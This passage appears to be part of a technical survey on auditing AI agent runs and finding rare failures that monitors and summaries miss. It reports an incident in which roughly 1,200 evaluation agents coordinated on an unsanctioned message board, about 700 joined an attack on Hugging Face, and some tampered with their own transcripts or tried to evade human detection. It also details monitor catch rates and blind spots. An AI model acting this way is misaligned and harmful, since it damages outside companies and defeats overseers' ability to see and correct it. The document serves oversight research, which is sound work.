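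To measure the missed cases, someone would have to read sessions that the judge had cleared. About 4,900 of the public sessions had no severe flag for monitor evasion. Reading 300 of them at random would take about 175 hours at the 30 to 40 minutes per run that Deshpande and colleagues' annotators needed, which seems feasible for a study of this size. If the reviewer found nothing, then by the rule of three up to 1% of the cleared sessions, or about 49, could still be missed cases. Since the judge found roughly 95 cases, its catch rate, which is currently unknown, would then be at least 66% or so.

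The 2% also excludes honest mistakes, because under the rubric a false claim is not severe if the agent had some basis for believing it. The database agent would have one, since its backup command returned no error. So a company that wants to know how often agents leave it without a usable backup needs a different rubric.

### Models reading for investigators

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they tried to understand what had happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies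 AI safety.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and two main sources of data. One was a message board containing over 70,000 messages and files, spread over 1.2 million entries because agents had split most files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators used an estimated $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

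GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, making twelve sweeps through all the transcripts and looking for a different kind of behaviour each time, such as taking part in the attack or trying to warn a human. For each stretch of text that fitted into its input, it listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, looked up some of the transcripts and wrote a report. These reports and other analyses came to well over a thousand pages, too much for three people to digest in the time they had. They say they didn't have time to read much of the analysis from the sweeps on joint projects and team structures.

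The process is another hierarchy of summaries. A failure could be missed because the model didn't list it, rated it low or left it out of a report, or because nobody read the report.

### Complete data and missed behaviour

The investigators measured one kind of omission, missing transcripts. They drew 100 random messages from the board and had an agent search the transcripts for the author of each. If a message's author did not appear in the transcripts, that would mean a transcript was missing. This works because the board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events.

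The test showed early on that the transcripts were incomplete. OpenAI had first provided about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The first search traced only 3 of 15 sampled messages about the attack to an author in that set, and a later search by OpenAI traced 6. In a larger replication, OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of agent activity. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller collection.

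In the final set, the search found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely or certain author for another 6. With one message in 100 untraced, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of messages whose author is in the set is about 95.3%. The investigators' estimate of "well over 95%" is therefore reasonable but slightly stronger than this sample alone supports. Many transcripts have small gaps, so the investigators estimate that they hold a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

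These figures describe the collected transcripts but don't measure how often GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked an important event in them. The investigators report no catch rate for the twelve sweeps, though they do report some misses. A sweep for agents that had tampered with their own transcripts led to at least 96 confirmed cases, about 7% of transcripts, but missed several others that the investigators knew about. An earlier sweep for deception in general had missed this behaviour entirely. The investigators discovered it during follow-up work and then added a sweep for it.

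The sweep for agents that considered alerting a human also produced false positives. It returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. People can check all ten cases, but nobody could check all the text that the sweep passed over. Wijk and colleagues say that their scans for attempts to evade detection by humans can't rule out much clearer examples, especially if these happened only a few times.

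### The limits the investigators stated

Wijk and colleagues call their analysis agents "often-unreliable". One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and another reported made-up differences between two datasets. The researchers did not notice some of these errors for a while and expect that others remain. Spot checks were difficult because a single message or line of reasoning was often hard to interpret without a lot of context.

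The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One write-up did not make clear that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the same behaviour, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. A second review does little to correct a summary if both agents have the same bias, and here it would have made the summary worse.

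The investigators had a further reason for caution because GPT-5.6 Sol itself accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have detected one. Having an unrelated model also read part of the data would have been a useful check, although that model might well share some of the same weaknesses.

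They still judge that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI assistance. That seems right, and the main findings rest on evidence beyond the model's judgment, such as the messages themselves. Claims that something did not happen are less well supported, because the sweeps could have missed it.

Chen and colleagues use this investigation as an example of why the tools for reading transcripts need evaluation too. Evaluating them requires runs with known failures. METR's *MALT* (2025) noted that hardly any such runs were public for realistic agent tasks, which limited how well a monitor's accuracy could be measured, and released 10,919 labelled transcripts to help. Investigators could first run a sweep on labelled transcripts like these and count how many known cases it finds. The result would be at best a rough guide to how well the sweep would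 work on an incident in which hundreds of agents worked together.

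## Methods for finding failures that a grouping has hidden

Investigators can't tell from labelled transcripts which labels in a new set of runs hide a failure. Software verification, statistics and agent security offer methods to look for such labels. These methods differ mainly in what the evaluator must know or control beforehand.

### Splitting a label after a false alarm

Clarke and colleagues introduced counterexample-guided refinement in 2000. The method starts from a coarse over-approximation and splits a label only where its coarseness causes a false alarm. Suppose again that the database agent's software stops every run whose backup file is empty. The coarse model has the labels "backup done", "migration failed", "restored" and "data lost".

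1. A program searches the coarse model for a path to "data lost". It finds one that goes from "backup done" through "migration failed".
2. It tries to follow this path in the detailed system, starting from every situation that "backup done" covers. Runs with a complete backup restore the data after a failed migration, and the software has already stopped those with an empty one, so the alarm is false.
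3. The program examines the label where the path broke. "Migration failed" covers a situation that real runs reach (a complete backup) and another from which data loss would follow (an empty one). Asking whether the file is empty separates the two.
4. It applies the new question to every label, which splits "backup done" into "valid backup" and "empty backup", and searches again. An empty backup now leads only to a stopped run, so no path to data loss remains.

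If the software doesn't stop such runs, a run with an empty backup and a failed migration completes the path. The method then reports a real failure and makes no split. That is a good result for someone looking for failures, because an accident that happens once in 2,000 runs turns up without anyone running the agent 2,000 times. An evaluator who wants every label to imply a single verdict would still have to split "backup done". (The game-based bounds would prompt that split, because the best and worst cases are far apart.)

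Without a detailed model of the agent and its surroundings, the check has to use recorded runs. Suppose the migration failed in 15 of 300 recorded runs. In 14 of those 15, the disk had enough space and the agent restored the data. In the other, the disk was nearly full, the backup was empty and the agent lost the data. A model with one state per label contains a path from "disk fine" through "backup done" and "migration failed" to "data lost", because each step occurs in some run, but no run follows the whole path. The analyst therefore looks for a recorded detail that separates the run that lost the data from the 14 that restored it. The backup's file size does this, so the analyst splits "backup done" into valid and empty backups.

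The split is correct, but the evidence for it is weaker than in Clarke and colleagues' method, because a path that doesn't appear in the recorded runs may just be rare. After 14 successful restorations, up to 19% of failed migrations with enough disk space could still end in data loss.

### Learning the questions from logs

Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) aim to automate this loop for agents in *TriCEGAR*. Whenever the agent calls a tool, their software records the call and a snapshot of variables the developer has chosen, such as whether the tests passed. It then builds a tree of yes/no questions about these variables. The answers for each snapshot lead to a leaf of the tree, and each leaf is an abstract state.

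The software chooses the question whose answer best predicts the agent's next tool. If a question splits a set of snapshots $B$ into $B_1$ and $B_0$, its information gain is

$$H(B) - \frac{|B_1|}{|B|}H(B_1) - \frac{|B_0|}{|B|}H(B_0), \qquad H(B) = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of snapshots in $B$ after which the agent calls tool $a$. The entropy $H$ is zero if the next tool is always the same, and 1 bit if two tools are equally common. Suppose the agent commits its code after half the snapshots and edits a file after the rest. If it commits exactly when the tests have passed, asking about the tests gains the full bit.

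This rule can't find the empty backup because the database agent calls the migration tool after every backup. The entropy is already zero, so a question about the file size can't reduce it. The tree only separates situations that the agent treats differently, and an agent that hasn't noticed a failure acts as it would after a success.

Koohestani and colleagues also mention sorting snapshots by whether the run later violates a safety property. That would help, but there is little data to work with when failures are rare. Suppose three of the 300 backups were empty and one of those three runs lost its data. Asking about the file size then gains about 0.023 bits of information. Any question that happens to single out the one bad run, such as whether it took more than 41 minutes, gains 0.032 bits, so the software would choose that question over the one about file size, even though the empty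 backup caused the failure and the running time was a coincidence.

The software builds a Markov decision process from the finished tree, using tools as the actions and treating transitions that never occurred as impossible. A model checker then computes the highest achievable chance of success and the lowest achievable chance of failure. Both figures assume the most favourable choice of tools, but a safety reviewer would also want to know the highest chance of failure.

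The model also gives each run an anomaly score, the log-likelihood

$$\ell = \sum_i \log P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the abstract state before tool call $a_i$. The software flags a run if its score is too many standard deviations below the average of earlier runs. To judge a run in progress, it compares scores at fixed points, such as after 10 or 20 steps, using only earlier runs that lasted at least that long. A run with an empty backup has the same labels as a normal one, so it gets the same score. The formula also scores only the outcome of a tool call, not the choice of tool. If just one earlier run deleted its backup, a second run that does the same thing with the same result gets a probability of 1 for that step.

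Koohestani and colleagues tried the system on a simple agent that reads and writes files. They generated 1,000 normal traces from random file operations and 1,000 with planted anomalies, such as extreme lengths or unbalanced numbers of reads and writes. The system detected both kinds but raised many false alarms about the balance of reads and writes. They don't report detection or false-alarm rates. They suggest using refinement to fix the false alarms, but the prototype doesn't include the refinement loop yet. The experiment therefore shows that the logging, tree, model and score work together, but it doesn't test whether refinement finds hidden failures.

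Even a finished loop could not learn a split from cases missing from the log. If all 300 backups were complete, no question about file size would separate them. The loop would also miss the split if some backups were empty but the developer never chose file size as a variable.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Importance splitting, which dates from the 1950s, doesn't wait for a rare failure to occur in an ordinary run. The tester chooses a series of levels that lead up to the failure and estimates the chance of getting from each level to the next. The probability of the failure is the product

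$$p = p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_m.$$

Suppose the database agent loses data only if the disk fills up, the backup is then incomplete, the migration fails, and the attempt to restore the data fails too. If each of these four events has a probability of 0.1 once the previous ones have happened, the agent loses data in one run out of 10,000 on average.

The tester starts 1,000 runs, and the disk fills up in about 100 of them. The tester saves the complete state of each of these runs at that moment, then starts 1,000 continuations from randomly chosen saved states. About 100 of the continuations reach the second level, and the tester repeats the procedure twice more. Multiplying the four observed shares gives the estimate.

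Under ideal assumptions, the variance of this estimate, relative to $p^2$, is approximately

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{1-p_k}{1000\,p_k} = 4 \times \frac{0.9}{100} = 0.036,$$

which corresponds to a typical error of 19%. For $N$ plain runs the relative variance is $(1-p)/(Np)$, so matching 0.036 takes about 278,000 of them. Splitting needs only 4,000, and 3,000 of those start partway through. With 4,000 plain runs, there would be a 67% chance of seeing no failure at all.

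*Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) explains that, for a given number of levels, the variance is smallest when all levels are equally likely. Testers rarely know these probabilities beforehand, so in adaptive versions they set the levels during the test. They score each run by how close it came to the failure, discard the lowest-scoring runs and replace them with new continuations of better ones. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) finds that, with many runs, this is as precise as placing fixed levels optimally. Agent runs are harder to score. Engineers who simulate collisions can use the distance between two vehicles, but there is no obvious measure of how close an agent is to losing a database.

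The ideal calculation also assumes that every run at a level has the same chance of reaching the next. Lagnoux and Lezaud (2016), in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, analyse the case where this chance depends on where in the level a run starts, which increases the variance of the estimate. A level is a collapsed region, so like any other label it can mix different cases. Suppose 10% of the situations saved at the first level always lead to the second and the rest never do. Restarting from them adds no information, because each outcome is already fixed. After 1,000 runs and 1,000 continuations, the estimated chance of reaching the second level would have a typical error of 33%, compared with 31% if the tester had let the original 1,000 runs continue.

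### Restarts, and failures that skip the levels

To continue a run from the moment the disk fills up, a tester has to restore the agent's conversation, its files, the database and any running programs. Each continuation needs its own copy of all of these, or one could change another's files. Repeating the recorded commands doesn't reliably recreate that state, because a server may return a different response the second time.

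Some training systems already save much of this. *Belayer* (2026) describes one that saves a container's files using the layered storage of Docker, a tool for running isolated environments, and saves its running programs using CRIU, a tool that freezes and restores processes. The system does much of this while waiting for the language model's next response, so the agent loses little time. It was designed to recover from crashes during training, but a tester could use similar snapshots for splitting. The snapshots wouldn't cover anything outside the container, such as a sent email or a record in another company's system, so the tester would have to simulate those services.

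Restarted runs can also fail for reasons that would not have affected the original run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarted agents from intermediate points to find where runs went wrong. Some replays failed, and 31% of the continuations used up the agent's remaining budget. In splitting, such a continuation counts as not reaching the next level, which is correct only if the original run would have had the same budget left.

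If restarts are impossible, importance sampling is an alternative, although Yang, Mittal and colleagues tested it only on short texts. They point out that searching for rare outputs may also reveal how the model can reach the failure.

Splitting doesn't count failures that bypass the chosen levels. If the agent also deletes the production database by mistake in one run out of 5,000, while the disk still has plenty of space, the total risk of losing data is 3 in 10,000, but the estimate converges on 1 in 10,000 however many runs the tester adds. The first 1,000 runs have an 18% chance of containing such a deletion, but the tester will miss it if the software abandons every run in which the disk hasn't filled up by some deadline. It is therefore worth letting the first batch run to the end and checking it for lost data. Levels based on a score avoid the problem only if every route to the failure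 passes through them.

### Searching for failures in games and simulations

Researchers were using search to find failures in reinforcement-learning agents before language-model agents became common. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) developed one such method, STARLA, in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They tested it on Cart-Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. A fault occurs when the agent drives the cart off the track or the car over the wrong edge.

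STARLA groups situations by the agent's estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Two situations share an abstract state if, for every action, the estimates fall into the same interval of width $d$. A genetic algorithm then starts from randomly generated runs and favours those with low reward, little difference between the agent's two preferred actions, or a high predicted chance of a fault. It combines two runs by joining the beginning of one to the end of another at a shared abstract state, and sometimes changes a situation slightly. A joined run might be impossible, because the two situations at the join have similar estimates but may differ in other ways, so STARLA executes the final candidates to check them.

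Given 5,441 executed runs each in Cart-Pole, STARLA found 2,367 faulty runs on average and random testing found 1,789. Given 2,948 each in Mountain Car, they found 466 and 390. These are gains of 32% and 19%, but random testing found faults in 33% and 13% of its runs, so the experiment gives little indication of how well STARLA would find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

STARLA's results on coarseness are more useful here. STARLA predicts faults from the abstract states that a run visited, and Zolfagharian and colleagues measured how accurate these predictions were in Cart-Pole for several interval widths.

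| Number of abstract states | Accuracy of fault prediction |
|---|---|
| 195,073 | 63% |
| 15,206 | 92% |
| 1,035 | 97% |
| 48 | 79% |
| 4 | 77% |

Predicting "no fault" for every run would be right about 65% of the time. The predictor does no better with the finest grouping, probably because few runs share a state and it can't apply what it learns from one run to another. Very coarse groupings lose information that distinguishes faulty runs. The best width was 1 in Cart-Pole and 500 in Mountain Car, so a width that works for one task may not work for another.

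Grouping by the agent's own estimates has the same weakness as TriCEGAR's rule. An agent that doesn't know its backup is empty will give the same estimates as it would if the backup were complete, so the grouping can put both situations in the same state.

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) looked for dangerous situations from which to test a trained agent. Their program searches the video game Super Mario Bros. for any sequence of moves that completes a level, backtracking whenever Mario dies. The dangerous situations, called boundary states, are points on the successful path where a wrong move leads to certain death. The tester replays the path up to a boundary state, hands control to the agent for 40 steps and records whether the agent survives.

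The agent with the most available moves failed about 38% of these tests, and the agent with the fewest failed about 10%. These percentages measure how often an agent fails once it is in danger, not how often it gets into danger. Starting slightly before or after a boundary state exposed failures that did not appear when starting exactly at one. The search took minutes on a laptop, while training took several days on a cluster.

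The search takes longer when outcomes are random. To be 90% sure of seeing an outcome that follows an action 10% of the time, the program has to repeat the action 22 times. For an outcome with a probability of 1%, it would need about 230 repetitions of every action in every situation it visits. These repetitions are quick in a game but slow for an agent that has to wait for a language model and a database.

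Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026) propose a similar search for language-model agents in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*. The search delays a tool's reply, returns stale data or removes part of a response, and looks for the smallest change that makes the agent break a rule. For the database agent, making the backup command report success but leave an empty file would be enough on its own. A tester can then study a 1% event in every run and learn how often the agent checks the file, but not how often real disks fail this way. Paduraru and colleagues report no experiments with their framework, so it is not yet known how much the search would help with language-model agents.

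### Checking rules before the details disappear

A program can also check each tool call against a set of rules before anyone groups the run into phases or summarizes it. Paduraru and colleagues call these rules contracts. A step contract applies to one record and might allow only certain agents to use a tool. A trace contract applies to the run so far and might require a verification step shortly before any action with outside effects. When an agent breaks a contract, the program identifies the first offending step and saves the random seed and tool outputs so developers can replay the run.

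Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, built and tested a system of this kind. VIGIL enforces the written instructions that come with an agent's "skills", which are packages of guidance, scripts and tools. A language model translates the instructions into formal rules, and a logic solver checks them before each tool call. The rule for the database agent could be

$$\text{migrate using backup } x \;\Rightarrow\; \text{an earlier successful check of } x.$$

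The shared $x$ matters because a check of some other file wouldn't count. VIGIL first converts each call in the raw record into an event with an action, named arguments, a success or error status and part of the output. This is also an abstraction, but it keeps details that a phase label drops.

The main test used 152 runs, 72 of which broke a rule. Two of the comparison systems, AgentSpec and Progent, judge each call when the agent proposes it. The third was a language model that read the whole run.

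| Method | Violations caught (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's advantage comes from violations that involve several steps. On a benchmark where a single call usually reveals the violation, its performance was almost the same as the judge's. VIGIL also relies on argument values. Without them, the share of violations it caught in the main test fell from 95.8% to 63.9%.

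The remaining errors come from missing events and inaccurate rules. In one missed case, the agent ran a script that created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. VIGIL detected only one call because both actions took place inside the script. In one false alarm, VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment because the language model had turned a rule about bulk calendar changes into a rule about all calendar changes.

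Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills, replacing outside commands with harmless stand-ins. It raised 44 alerts, 34 of them for real violations. In one case, an agent overwrote an existing file despite an instruction never to do so. Violations were common in this sample, but if only one run in 1,000 broke a rule, the error rates from the main test would make about 99% of the alerts false.

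Checking a run took 4.4 seconds on average, almost all of it for the language model's translation, which developers can store and reuse. Simpler checks, such as recomputing a total from the tool results, don't need a language model. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compares such checks with a monitor that looks for unusual behaviour. The checks caught 60% of failures and the monitor caught 54%. The monitor also flagged 11 of 63 correct runs, while the checks flagged none. But the researchers wrote the checks after looking at failures from these same runs, so the checks may catch less than 60% of failures in new runs.

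### Reading a random sample under every label

Rules find only failures that someone has thought of. To find the others, a person has to read complete runs, and grouping the runs first can help decide which ones to read. In a stratified audit, the evaluator draws a separate random sample from each group.

Suppose the database agent has completed 10,000 runs and reviewers have time to read 300. A plain random sample has only a 14% chance of including any of the five runs that ended in data loss. The evaluator could divide the reading like this instead:

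| Labels at the end of the run | Runs | Runs to read |
|---|---|---|
| Migrated, verified | 9,500 | 195 |
| Migration failed, restored | 495 | 100 |
| Migration failed, data lost | 5 | 5 |

Reading the five losses is certain to reveal the empty backups, provided the log records the file size. But this sample includes only 195 successful runs, compared with 285 in a proportional sample. If 1% of the successful runs also have an empty backup, the chance of reading at least one of those is 86% with 195 runs and 94% with 285. Grouping also doesn't help in choosing which of the 9,500 successful runs to read, since the labels don't distinguish them.

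Because the groups have different sampling rates, the evaluator has to weight the results. If $N_g$ is the size of a group, $n_g$ the number of runs read in it and $x_g$ the number with an empty backup, the estimated overall rate is

$$\hat{p} = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N} \cdot \frac{x_g}{n_g}.$$

With empty backups in two of the 195 successful runs, none of the 100 restored runs and all five losses, this gives 1.0%. Simply dividing 7 by 300 would give 2.3%.

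More labels aren't always better, because each group gets fewer readings. If the evaluator divided the same 300 readings equally among 20 groups, each would get 15, and a group with 15 clean runs could still have a failure rate of up to 18%. A reasonable compromise is to read every run in very small groups, set a minimum number of readings for groups where a failure would do serious harm, and use the rest on the largest group. A judge such as Scout could suggest extra runs to read, but these shouldn't replace the randomly chosen ones, because finding no failures in the judge's selection puts no bound on the failures the judge overlooks.

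### What each method requires

| Method | Must someone name the failure? | Must the tester restart runs? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample-guided refinement | Yes | No | A detailed model of the system |
| TriCEGAR's anomaly score | No | No | Many recorded runs and checking false alarms |
| Importance splitting | Yes, and the levels before it | Yes, from every level | Thousands of runs and snapshots |
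| Search-based testing | Yes | Yes, from chosen situations | Thousands of simulated runs |
| Rules on tool calls | Yes | No | Writing rules, seconds per run and checking alerts |
| Stratified audit | No | No | 30 to 40 minutes of reading per run |

Only the anomaly score and the audit can reveal a failure that nobody has named, and the anomaly score is computed from labels, which may already be missing the evidence. An audit is therefore the most sensible way to start with an unfamiliar agent. Once a reviewer has found one empty backup, a program can check the file size in all 10,000 recorded runs with very little compute, and a rule can block future migrations that would rely on an empty file.

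Splitting is worthwhile when the failure is known but too rare to measure directly. At 115,000 tokens a run, the 278,000 plain runs would use about 32 billion tokens, compared with less than half a billion for the 4,000 split runs. Splitting also takes engineering time, because the environment must be able to restore each snapshot. For a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, doing a few hundred plain runs and checking the file size therefore takes less work.
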